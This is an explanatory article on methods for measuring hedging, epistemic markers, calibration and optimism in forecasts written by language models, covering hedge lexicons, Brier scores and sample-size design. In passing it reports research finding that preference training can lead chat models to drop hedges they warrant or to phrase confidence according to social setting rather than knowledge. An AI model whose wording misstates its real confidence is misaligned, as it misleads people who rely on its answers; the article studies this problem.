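# Measuring hedging, epistemic markers and optimism in model-written forecasts

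## What hedging, commitment and optimism mean in a forecast

A model-written forecast is text generated by a language model about what will or may happen. It can be a single probability with a few reasons, or a scenario that covers several years over many pages. The wording also conveys how certain the prediction is, how firmly each claim is asserted and how hopeful the outlook is. Most of the tools for measuring these qualities come from older fields. Linguists have studied hedging since the early 1970s, and meteorologists have scored probability forecasts against the weather for even longer.

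The following forecast is an invented example, 79 words long:

> (1) AI systems could possibly transform many industries by 2030. (2) It is likely that at least one company will report annual AI revenue above $200 billion for 2028. (3) Some experts worry about job losses, but others expect new jobs to appear. (4) Progress may slow if energy supply falls short. (5) There is a 30% chance that Congress passes a federal licensing law for AI models by the end of 2028. (6) With careful stewardship, AI will help humanity build a brighter future.

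Most people would probably call this passage cautious and mildly upbeat. That impression runs together five properties: hedging, decisiveness, commitment, tone and optimism.

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "could" and "possibly" in sentence 1 or "may" in sentence 4. A booster, such as "certainly", strengthens a claim. Both are epistemic markers, which are expressions of how sure the writer is. Hedge density is the number of hedges per thousand words.

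Decisiveness is how certain a claim sounds to a reader. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines it as the probability, from 0 to 1, that a reader would give to the claim being true, judging from the wording alone. Earlier studies recorded only whether a hedge was present, which treats "possibly" and "very likely" alike. Each claim gets its own score because one answer can contain both firm and hedged claims. In an example from Yona and colleagues, a model states flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician and then adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses decisiveness in the same sense.

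A scorer has to decide what the claim is before scoring its decisiveness. If the claim in sentence 5 is that Congress passes the law, a reader who trusts the wording will put its decisiveness at about 0.3. If the claim is that the chance equals 30%, the sentence reads as fully decisive. For forecasts, it is more useful to treat the event as the claim, because that is what people later check. Sentence 3 is hard to score for another reason: it has no obvious hedge, but it leaves the future of jobs open by setting two opinions side by side. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that writers can express doubt implicitly like this, but restrict their own measure to explicit hedges.

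Commitment is the degree to which a text makes claims that events could prove wrong. CEDA's *making better economic forecasts*, an article from an Australian economic think tank, draws on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political prediction and lists what a forecaster must specify: an objective outcome, a time and a probability. A forecast of a 23% chance that "Mikhail Gorbachev will no longer be the functional leader of the Soviet Union" within two years meets all three requirements. A warning that Gorbachev's position will face a serious challenge next year does not, because its author can always find some event that counts as one.

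Sentence 5 is both uncertain and committed by this standard. The writer gives the licensing law a 30% chance of passing, and anyone can look up in January 2029 whether it passed. If it passes, that won't refute the forecast, because things with a 30% chance do happen. But the result can be scored, and enough scores like this will show whether a forecaster is bad.

Sentence 6, by contrast, contains "will" and no hedge, but it commits the writer to nothing. It has no date and no measure of "brighter", and its opening phrase gives the writer an excuse in advance. If the future turns out badly, the writer can say the stewardship was not careful enough. Sentence 1 has a deadline, but nothing that happens by 2030 could prove it false. Even if AI transformed no industry at all, the writer could still say that it could have. Sentence 2 is almost resolvable, meaning precise enough for someone to judge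 it true or false later, but a judge would first need to know what counts as "AI revenue" at a company that also sells advertising or cloud storage.

Readers most easily confuse tone with optimism. Tone is how positive or negative the wording is, whatever outcome it describes. Optimism is rating good outcomes as more likely, or bad ones as less likely, than the evidence or results warrant. Sentence 6 has a warm tone, but nobody can tell whether it is optimistic because it gives no probability to compare with the evidence or results. A grim text can be optimistic. Suppose a model describes in harrowing detail a power failure that kills thousands and gives it a 5% chance, but such failures happen 20% of the time. The forecast is optimistic despite its bleak tone because it understates the risk. Judging optimism also requires deciding which outcomes are good, and reasonable people will disagree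 about the licensing law in sentence 5.

### Fuzzy categories, approximators and shields

Lakoff (1972), in *Hedges*, was concerned with truth as a matter of degree. Doubt was not the main concern when linguists first wrote about hedges. The journal version, Lakoff (1973), starts from experiments in which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider asked people to rank animals by how well they matched the ideal of a bird. People ranked robins highest, followed by eagles, then chickens, ducks and geese, then penguins and pelicans, with bats barely on the scale. Lakoff argued that if being a bird were a yes-or-no matter, people should have balked at the task or answered at random.

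Lakoff defines hedges as words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy", and they make these degrees explicit. "A penguin is sort of a bird" is true or close to true, but "A robin is sort of a bird" is false because a robin is fully a bird. The paper's list of hedges includes words that blur a claim, such as "roughly" and "more or less", and words that sharpen it, such as "very", "really" and "strictly speaking". Many later writers use "hedge" only for words that blur, as does the definition above.

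Lakoff's degrees measure how well a description applies, not how probable it is. On the paper's rough scale, a man of 5 feet 11 inches is tall to degree 0.8. The 0.8 does not mean he has a one in five chance of being short, since everyone may know his exact height. Similarly, a model that writes "by 2028 AI will essentially replace junior programmers" may be fully confident about what will happen. "Essentially" leaves open how much replacement would count, which weakens the commitment but may not indicate how confident the model is.

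Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, distinguished approximators from shields, based on the talk of doctors in a pediatric intensive-care unit. An approximator changes the content of a claim, as in "His feet were sort of blue", which describes a color other than plain blue. A shield changes only the speaker's commitment to the claim, as in "I think his feet were blue". They divided approximators into adaptors, such as "sort of", which apply a word to an untypical case, and rounders, such as "about". Shields are either plausibility shields, such as "I think" and "probably", or attribution shields, such as "according to her estimates", which attribute the claim to somebody else.

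"Likely" in sentence 2 is a plausibility shield. "Some experts worry" in sentence 3 works as an attribution shield, and a program that searches for words like "may" will miss it. Changing "above $200 billion" to "around $200 billion" would add an approximator to sentence 2, and someone would then have to decide whether $185 billion is close enough.

Viadrina's *Hedging*, a survey of the literature on a German university's website, disputes this division. It agrees with the linguist Skelton, who in 1988 called the division "sustainable only in the abstract". People often say "about" because they are unsure, so the approximator also acts as a shield. This is a good objection to sorting words into two permanent lists, but a weaker one to a test that removes the word from a particular sentence and checks whether the same events would still make the claim true. Removing "around" from the revenue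 forecast changes which figures count, while removing "it is likely that" does not. The survey also argues that expressions are hedges only in context and that no clear-cut list of hedges is therefore possible, which is a limitation of counting hedges with a word list.

### Hedges that do not report doubt

Writers sometimes hedge claims they are quite sure of. Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, gives several reasons for hedging, drawn from research articles and from interviews with the academics who write them. Some hedges are there for accuracy, such as "X may cause Y" when the evidence shows only that much. Others protect the author's reputation in case the claim turns out to be wrong. Others are a courtesy, such as "we suggest that", which treats readers as colleagues entitled to make up their own minds. An earlier paper on the same subject, *Writing without conviction?*,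 likewise lists precision, caution and "diplomatic deference". Only the hedge for accuracy directly reports doubt. A protective hedge depends on how much a mistake would harm the writer, and a courteous one depends on who is reading.

The amount of hedging varies greatly with the kind of text. Hyland counted hedges in 56 research articles from eight disciplines, about 330,000 words in all, and found an average of 14.6 per thousand words. The rate was 20.0 in marketing and 18.5 in philosophy, compared with 9.6 in physics and 8.2 in electrical engineering. At the overall average, the 79-word example would contain about one hedge, but it has at least four. Hyland also compared research articles with university textbooks in three disciplines and found hedges almost three times as common in the articles.

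Physicists may hedge less because they control their variables better and really are surer, which is part of Hyland's own explanation, and textbooks mostly repeat what a field has already settled. These figures therefore do not prove that hedging is only convention. They do show that a hedge density cannot be interpreted without knowing the genre. A model asked for an academic-sounding report will hedge the way academic prose does.

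Better evidence comes from cases where the subject stays the same and the social situation changes. The Viadrina survey cites the linguist Janet Holmes, who found that women often used hedges to signal solidarity with the listener rather than to express uncertainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people hedged more when speaking to someone of higher status. Listeners seem to know that people hedge for social reasons, and to correct for it. They took "possible" to mean a higher chance for deafness than for insomnia, though the two conditions were equally common, presumably because they suspected the speaker was trying to be gentle.

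Ulmer and colleagues then tried something similar on language models. They put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and varied only the social setting. The model might play an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect under interrogation, or a citizen addressing a monarch. Without a social setting, most models stated their confidence in words or numbers but not both, or did not state it at all. Under a strict hierarchy, they almost always stated it, often in both forms. How well their stated confidence matched the correctness of their answers also varied widely between settings. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind current ones, and the questions tested trivia rather than forecasting. But since every setting used the same questions, harder questions cannot explain the extra expressions of confidence.

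A missing hedge is not a reliable sign of certainty either. Ulmer and colleagues report earlier work in which reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, gave plain statements higher scores than statements with boosters and gave statements with hedges negative scores. A language model trained with such a reward model may learn to drop its hedges even when it is uncertain.

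A model's wording can therefore misstate its confidence in two ways. Yona and colleagues use "unnecessary hedging" for expressing doubt about a claim of which the model is certain, and "lack of hedging" for failing to express doubt that the model does have. Detecting either requires an estimate of the model's intrinsic confidence that does not come from the wording itself.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

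The meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished three properties of a forecast. Consistency is agreement between the forecast and the forecaster's best judgment, quality is agreement between the forecast and what happened, and value is the help the forecast gives to someone making a decision. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists whose website is a standard introduction to the subject, uses Murphy's terms. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality and hardly any value, and much the same is true of "AI companies will release new models next year."

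A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose a model gives each of ten bills a 30% chance of passing. If three pass, the model is calibrated at 30%. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gives an example of poor calibration from a set of 85 real rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time.

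Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Suppose a model gives four bills chances of 40%, 35%, 10% and 5%, and the first two pass. Every bill that passed had a higher probability than every bill that failed, so the discrimination is perfect. The calibration is poor because the average forecast was 22.5% and half the bills passed.

The Brier score puts both into one number. For n forecasts with probabilities p and outcomes o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, it is the mean squared difference:

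$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. Sentence 5 will score (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if Congress passes the law and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not. The average score for the forecasts on the four bills is (0.36 + 0.4225 + 0.01 + 0.0025)/4, or about 0.20. Brier's own formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double these figures. Scores from two papers are directly comparable only if both use the same version.

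A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and of no use to anyone. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day. One forecaster says 100% and 0% in turn. Another says 50% every day. It does rain on half the days for which the second forecaster said 50%, so both are calibrated, though only one of them can tell anybody when to carry an umbrella. Foster and Hart show that the Brier score is the sum of two parts. To compute them, one sorts the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. The refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes within the groups, and it is low when each group contains only days of one kind. A further forecaster, who says 75% before rain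 and 25% before dry days, makes the difference plain:

| Forecast on rainy days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster who says 75% and 25% is miscalibrated and still far better than the one who always says 50%. The fault is also easy to repair, because anyone who notices the pattern can read 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%. No relabeling will extract information from a constant 50%. (Refinement is not quite the same thing as discrimination. A forecaster who said 25% before rain and 75% before dry days would have an equally perfect refinement score, with the discrimination exactly backwards and a Brier score of 0.5625.)

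A constant forecast is calibrated only if it matches the base rate, the share of all the events that happen. If only a tenth of the events occur, someone who says 50% about everything is badly calibrated. Saying 10% about everything would fix the calibration but be just as uninformative. Foster and Hart cite a 1998 proof by Foster and Rakesh Vohra that some procedures produce calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does, without any knowledge of weather. Foster and Hart conclude that one should test expertise with the Brier score and not with calibration alone.

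Brier also used the word "hedging", but in a sense that has little to do with Lakoff's. He meant forecasting something other than what one believes in order to get a better score. The Brier score removes the incentive to do this. Suppose a forecaster believes that the licensing law has a 30% chance of passing. Forecasting 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, where lower is better. Retreating to 50% for safety raises the expected score to 0.25, and rounding down to a confident 0% raises it to 0.30. But the Brier score can't penalize a forecaster who replaces the number with "Congress may pass a licensing law", because that sentence gives no probability to score.

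## Collecting forecasts so that doubt can be told from style

A model that writes "may" twelve times in one forecast could be unsure, or it could be copying the way people usually write forecasts. A single text can't show which, but a researcher can collect a set of texts while changing one thing at a time, either how uncertain the answer is or what kind of writing the prompt asks for. Hedging carries some information about doubt if it rises with the uncertainty, and any change in it when only the kind of writing changes is due to style.

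The earlier forecast was that a company will report more than $200 billion in AI revenue for 2028. A researcher could fix a definition of AI revenue and ask about three thresholds: $20 billion, $200 billion and $5 trillion. The topic and type of text would be the same for all three. Hardly anyone would doubt that some company will pass $20 billion, or that none will reach $5 trillion, so a model that hedges out of doubt should hedge most about $200 billion. A model that hedges equally at all three thresholds is probably hedging out of habit.

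### What to hold fixed

Each question needs a deadline and a named source for settling it. A usable prompt might read: "Will Congress pass a federal licensing law for AI models by December 31, 2028? Explain your forecast in 150 to 200 words." Asking for a probability in a second message, after the model has written its explanation, is safer because a model that has to give a number may leave doubt out of the text.

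The researcher should use the same prompt, model version and length limit throughout, collect all the answers within a few days, and store these details with every text. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, and a question that is uncertain in January may be nearly settled by June. Each sample should come from a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence it.

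Researchers also need to decide how much search access to give the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that many test questions come from prediction-market websites, so the crowd's probability may already be in the training data or the search results. A model that finds a market price of 30% can repeat it, and may also pick up the commentators' caution. Using new questions, and either switching search off or limiting it to a fixed set of articles, reduces this risk.

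Some researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero so that results repeat. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless the researcher is studying behavior at zero. Suppose a model writes "probably" in 60% of its answers to a question and "possibly" in 40%. At zero it would write "probably" nearly every time, hiding the variation the researcher wanted to see. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee repeatable results either. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts.

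### What chat training does to the wording

In 2023, chat models rarely volunteered doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models on 284 multiple-choice exam questions, using 49 prompts. When the prompt asked only for the answer, 5% of responses contained an epistemic marker. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the figure to 16%, and asking for expressions of certainty raised it to 65%. Across the prompts that asked for reasoning or certainty, boosters appeared in 20% of responses and hedges in 14%. Answers with hedges were right 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Answers with boosters were more accurate, at 53%, but still wrong almost half the time.

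Zhou and colleagues also tested how people respond to this wording. They showed 25 people hard trivia questions with the opening words of an answer from an imaginary assistant, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on nearly 90% each of answers with boosters and plain answers, which had no marker, but looked up about 90% of answers with hedges. A forecast without markers therefore sounds confident, and a corpus should record plain statements as a separate category. In a longer version of the game, five early wrong answers with boosters lowered people's scores in later rounds, even though the assistant's wording was reliable by then.

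The same study traced the models' habit to training on human preferences, where a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. One public reward model in the study gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with boosters 0.82 and statements with hedges −1.86 (the negative scores mentioned earlier). In the human comparisons used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. The gap is small, and some raters may have rejected a hedged answer simply because it was worse.

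Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed that ambiguity by adding only "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to an answer. They tested five reward models, including the one that Zhou and colleagues had used. All five preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When the hedge was added to the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. The bias has therefore persisted since the models of 2023, at least in reward models. How much of it carries over to a given chat model depends on the rest of that model's training.

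Preference training can also increase hedging. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a small model that describes images hedged more after training on ratings from a language model rather than from people. On one test, "seems to" and its variants rose from 82 occurrences to 315. Chat training therefore doesn't always remove hedges, and correcting every count upward would be a mistake.

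The control is to collect the same forecasts from the base model, which has been trained to continue text but not to chat. Zhou and colleagues found more hedges than boosters in base models and the reverse in versions trained on human feedback. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) reports that base models produced far fewer markers overall than chat versions. The first finding is about the balance between hedges and boosters and the second is about the total, so they are compatible, but a researcher who reported only one figure could draw the wrong conclusion.

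A base model does not reliably follow instructions, so its prompt should be a document it can continue, such as a page with two finished forecasts and the heading for a third. The finished forecasts have their own style, so the chat model should get the same page. This comparison is possible only when a developer has released both versions. The same pair of models can also be used to test whether chat training makes forecasts more optimistic.

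### Other reasons to hedge or sound sure

Models also learn where people tend to put words like "maybe". Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, examined a popular collection of training text and found that on question-and-answer websites, expressions of uncertainty tend to appear in answers and expressions of certainty in questions. When they added such phrases to trivia prompts, GPT-3 answered 42% correctly after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". One would expect the opposite if the model treated the phrases as reports of knowledge.

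Ulmer and colleagues found a similar link in later models. Markers that were more common in several large text collections also tended to be more common in the models' answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53 (1 would mean an identical order). They could not check whether the models had trained on those collections, so the correlations only suggest imitation. To control for imitation, a researcher can ask for the same forecast as a news item, an academic abstract and a private memo. If "may" appears twice as often in the abstract while the probability stays at 30%, the extra hedges come from the genre.

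Topic has a similar effect. When Ulmer and colleagues asked models 100 questions from each of several exam subjects, whether the models expressed uncertainty in words, numbers, both or neither varied widely by subject. Some subjects are harder than others, so if a model hedges more about elections than about chip production, that is weak evidence of a difference in style. Each topic should have the same number of questions, some nearly settled and some open, so that the researcher can compare hedging within a topic before comparing topics.

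The wording of a prompt can change the forecast itself as well as its style. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), one prompt produced a mean forecast of 50% on a set of 100 questions, while two prompts about base rates and frequencies together averaged 38.4%. A study that uses only one prompt can't separate the model's habits from the prompt's influence. Three or four paraphrases are a reasonable minimum. None should contain epistemic markers, so "Will Congress pass the law?" is better than "Could Congress possibly pass the law?" *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating with language models, points out that deciding which prompts are equivalent is a substantive judgment. A prompt that says "be careful" sets a different task from one that says "give your best guess", even if the rest of the wording is similar.

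Most of this evidence is about English. People express doubt differently across languages, and Ulmer and colleagues note that lists of markers hardly exist for other languages. The simplest control is to keep each corpus in one language. A researcher who needs two languages can translate the same questions and check whether the models keep the same order from most to least hedged, rather than compare raw rates. Didenko and colleagues did this with questions about cultural values in English and Russian. The order of the models held across languages and other changes of setting, even where scores moved by more than 20% of the scale.

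Length is easier to deal with, but ignoring it badly distorts comparisons. At Hyland's average of 14.6 hedges per thousand words, a 35-word text would contain about half a hedge and a 200-word text about three. If hedges fell at random, roughly 40% of the short texts and 95% of the long ones would contain at least one. A measure that records only whether a text contains a hedge will therefore make writers of longer texts look more doubtful. Hedge density corrects for this on average, but it varies widely in short texts, where a single "may" in 35 words gives a density of 29 per thousand words. Setting the length in the prompt is better than cutting long texts down afterwards, because writers may leave their qualifications to the end.

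### Human forecasts on the same questions

Human-written forecasts show how much hedging is normal for the genre, but they can be very short. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) covers 55,463 explanations from forecasting tournaments, with a mean length of 59.6 words and a median of 35. Asking a model for 200 words sets it a different task, so a fair comparison would ask for about 35. For forecasts about AI, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 1.7 million words of participants' explanations.

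*Scalable Delphi* (2026) shows why length matters when comparing hedging. It compares human explanations for a set of risk estimates with those of two models. A language model marked which of 11 patterns, including hedging, each explanation contained. The human explanations averaged 234 characters, Claude Opus's 414 and GPT's 736. GPT's explanations contained every pattern more often than the human ones, but this may be only because they were longer. Opus's contained hedging less often than the human ones despite being nearly twice as long, so length can't account for that difference.

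The human and model forecasts should answer the same questions at about the same date and with similar information, which is hard to arrange. Explanations written before chatbots became common are certainly human, but the questions they address have resolved, so a current model may know the results. New questions avoid that problem, but some of the people answering them may use a chatbot to write. The cleanest solution is to recruit forecasters for new questions and ask them to write without AI, though this is expensive.

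### A corpus of scenarios

For *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4*, Kozachek (2023) built a broadly similar corpus of scenarios. The study appeared on arXiv only in November 2026, but its models are those of early 2023. Kozachek took 1,080 short scenarios about Europe's future from 238 reports by public institutions and generated 1,080 more with each model. Kozachek prompted each model for one sentence on a keyword, such as education or ecology, in a given year, and supplied three human scenarios as examples. GPT-3 was also fine-tuned on the human set.

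Forty-two experts in foresight, AI and language technology then judged 20 scenarios without knowing where they came from. They could not pick out the human ones. On average, a human scenario got 11.17 votes for "human" and 21.00 for "machine", while a GPT-4 scenario got 19.17 votes for "human". The experts responded to some difference between the texts but misinterpreted it. Their votes are a reason not to treat sounding human as evidence that a model hedges or predicts as people do.

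The models also wrote nearly the same thing about different decades. For ecology in 2030, 2040 and 2050, GPT-3.5 returned the same sentence about renewable hydrogen each time. GPT-4 changed the year and a few words, calling hydrogen "mainstream" in 2030, "vital" in 2040 and "integral" in 2050. Kozachek generated these texts within one session, so the models' earlier output was still in context and may have caused some of the repetition. A useful test for current models would be to ask the same question with several deadlines in separate conversations. If neither the probability nor the wording changes between 2030 and 2050, the wording is unlikely to reflect a judgment about time.

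Researchers could use Kozachek's corpus to compare vocabulary, length, tone and marker frequency between human and machine scenarios on the same themes. For instance, the human set contained 4,002 different words and GPT-4's contained 2,261. Tone is harder to compare because GPT-4 was instructed to produce "informative, goal-oriented and engaging" writing.

The corpus can't show how sure any of the writers were. A scenario describes a future that might happen, whether or not its author expects it to. "By 2030, renewable hydrogen has become a mainstream energy carrier" contains no hedge because scenarios are written as if that future had already arrived. The texts also give no probabilities, and most are too vague to resolve, so nobody could test their calibration. Since the human authors were not answering the models' prompts, the human and model texts match by theme but not question by question.

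### How many texts are enough

A researcher learns less from ten answers to one question than from one answer to each of ten questions. If the question about the licensing law is uncertain, all ten forecasts will probably contain hedges. The within-question correlation, ρ, measures this similarity as the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between questions. When ρ is 0, two texts on the same question are no more alike than two texts on different questions. When ρ is 1, all the texts on a question get the same score.

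Medical researchers face the same problem when they treat patients clinic by clinic, and *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives the standard correction, the design effect. For n questions with m samples each, the design effect D and the effective sample size are:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho \qquad\qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{D}$$

With 20 questions, 10 samples each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 200 texts therefore give as much information about the average as about 36 independent ones (200/5.5). Suppose hedge density averages 15 hedges per thousand words, with a standard deviation of 10. Treating all 200 texts as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.4, when the correct margin is about 3.3.

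More samples hardly help. As m grows, the effective size approaches n/ρ, which here is 40. More questions help a great deal, as these ways of spending the same 200 texts show:

| Questions | Samples per question | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.5 | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 36 | 22 |
| 40 | 5 | 67 | 43 |
| 100 | 2 | 133 | 105 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

The correlation may be higher than 0.5. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge the same items ten times each and found correlations from 0.50 to 0.93 on their main test set, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports correlations for newer models playing survey respondents, from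 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash. Those were short answers on a fixed scale. The wording of a 200-word forecast has more room to vary, so its correlation could be lower. A researcher should estimate it from a pilot.

The same arithmetic applies to Kozachek's scenarios. The 1,080 texts from a model consist of 30 for each combination of 12 keywords and three years. If the correlation were 0.5, they would be worth about 70 independent texts, or about 24 if the years made no difference and each keyword were effectively one question with 90 samples.

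Adding models does not necessarily add independent texts either. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers to each open-ended prompt from each of 25 models and found that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt, though some remains after accounting for that. Either way, texts on the same question belong in the same group in the analysis, whichever model wrote them.

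Miller recommends averaging the samples for each question and computing the standard error from those averages, which gives the right margin of error without estimating ρ. Here that leaves only 20 averages, which is still few. Didenko and colleagues cite a common minimum of about 50 groups for the usual corrections for grouped data, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that standard intervals can fail when questions are few or come in groups. Fifty questions with four samples each would also produce 200 texts, and at a correlation of 0.5 they would carry as much information as 80 independent ones. One sample from each of 200 questions would give more information still, but the researcher could not see how much the model's answers to the same question vary, which is one of the main clues to its intrinsic confidence.

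Comparing two conditions takes fewer texts than estimating an average, provided both conditions use the same questions. Suppose a researcher compares a chat model with its base version on the 20 questions, ten samples each, and subtracts one model's average from the other's on each question. Whatever makes the licensing law a doubtful topic affects both models, so it largely cancels out. If it cancelled completely, the variance of the difference would be one eleventh of what two separate sets of questions would give. But some questions will be harder for one model than for the other, so the gain will be smaller. By Miller's formula, if the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance.

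A pilot can show where the rest of the budget should go. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) splits the variation in scores into parts due to the questions, the prompt wording, the models and repetition. In a safety test scored by language models, using three prompts and three scoring models cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the simplest design. Using five prompts and repeating everything eight times cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. For forecasts, a pilot with ten questions, three paraphrases of each question and three samples of each paraphrase takes 90 texts. If hedge density varies more between paraphrases than between repeated samples, the money should go to more paraphrases, and if it varies most between questions, to more questions.

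## Counting hedges and other markers of uncertainty

The simplest way to measure hedge density is to have a program search each text for words on a fixed list. The program can search thousands of forecasts in seconds, and two researchers who use the same list and rules will get the same result. Most of the effort goes into choosing the list and finding out how often the search miscounts hedges.

### From a word list to a density

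*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) gives its rules for counting hedges and boosters in enough detail to copy. The researchers asked four language models who was at fault in personal disputes from Reddit and measured how confident the explanations sounded. They searched for 12 hedges, such as "might", "likely" and "seems", and seven boosters, such as "clearly" and "definitely".

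A word belongs in the lexicon only if writers use it to hedge in the kind of text under study. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva considered "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" but found no hedges in 200 random uses, so hedges probably make up less than 1.5% of all uses. Their texts were moral judgments, where "your reaction is reasonable" is a verdict. Researchers need to repeat the check for their own texts, because "a reasonable guess is 30%" could well be a hedge in a forecast.

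The program should match whole words. Otherwise it will find "may" in "mayor", "but" in "contribute" and "if" in "tariff". Some entries need to cover several endings, so that "seem" also matches "seems" and "seemed", and "uncertain" also matches "uncertainty". If the search ignores capital letters, it will count the month of May as a hedge, which is a bigger problem for forecasts than for most texts. Removing dates before the search fixes most of this.

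Negation can reverse a marker, as in "not clearly". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ignore a marker if "not", "never" or a similar word appears in the three words before it. This works better for boosters than for hedges. "It is not likely that the law will pass" still expresses some doubt, yet the rule discards "likely". The rule also discards "may" in "The bill will not pass but may return in 2029", although "not" applies only to "pass". For forecasts, it would be safer to apply the rule only to boosters and to list phrases such as "not certain" as hedges.

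Quotations were rare in the Reddit explanations, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva left them in. Forecasts quote officials and analysts more often. If a model reports a central banker's remark that inflation "may persist", the doubt is the banker's, so the program should exclude the quoted words or count them separately.

Hedge density also depends on how words are counted. The example forecast has 79 words, but a program that splits text at spaces will also count the six sentence numbers and get 85. Five hedges then give a density of 58.8 per 1,000 words instead of 63.3. Researchers should remove numbering, headings and tables before counting. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva drop explanations of fewer than 20 words because a single marker changes the scores of such short texts so much.

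Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compute a net score by subtracting hedges from boosters and dividing by text length, so higher scores mean more confident wording. A text with ten hedges and ten boosters gets the same score as a text with neither. Reporting hedge and booster densities alongside the net score distinguishes the two texts.

The last step is to check a sample by hand. Precision is the share of the program's matches that really are hedges, and recall is the share of the real hedges that the program finds. Reading 200 random matches is enough to estimate a precision of 80% to within about 5.5 percentage points. Recall takes longer to estimate, because someone has to read whole texts to find the hedges the program missed.

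### Two lists with the same score

Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, uses a different lexicon for economic forecasts. It has 21 hedging terms, including "could" and "may" but also "but", "however", "if" and "scenario". Both lexicons find five hedges in the example forecast and give it a density of 5/79 × 1000 = 63.3, but they agree on only three of the words:

| Expression | Sentence | Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Stevanović |
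|---|---|---|---|
| could | 1 | yes | yes |
| possibly | 1 | yes | yes |
| likely | 2 | yes | no |
| but | 3 | no | yes |
| appear | 3 | yes | no |
| may | 4 | yes | yes |
| if | 4 | no | yes |
| 30% chance | 5 | no | no |
| Hedges found | | 5 | 5 |

Counting "appear" as a hedge is a mistake, because here it means that the new jobs come into existence. Both lists also omit "30% chance", the most exact statement of uncertainty in the passage. A forecaster who replaced every "may" with a probability would therefore seem to have stopped hedging. Searching for percentages and odds as a separate category fixes this.

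Suppose a strict reader marks five expressions of doubt by hand: "could", "possibly", "likely", "may" and "30% chance". The first lexicon has a precision and recall of 80%, and Stevanović's has 60% for both. Each lexicon still gives the correct total of five, because its false matches equal its misses. The true number of hedges is the number of matches times precision divided by recall, so the total is correct whenever precision and recall are equal, however many errors the lexicon makes.

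A more lenient reader might also count "but", which joins the two opposing opinions in sentence 3, and "if", which makes the slowdown in sentence 4 conditional. That makes seven expressions to find. Stevanović's lexicon would then have 100% precision and 71% recall, while the other would have 80% precision and 57% recall. Which lexicon is better depends on what the reader counts as a hedge, so researchers need to write down their definition before they start checking.

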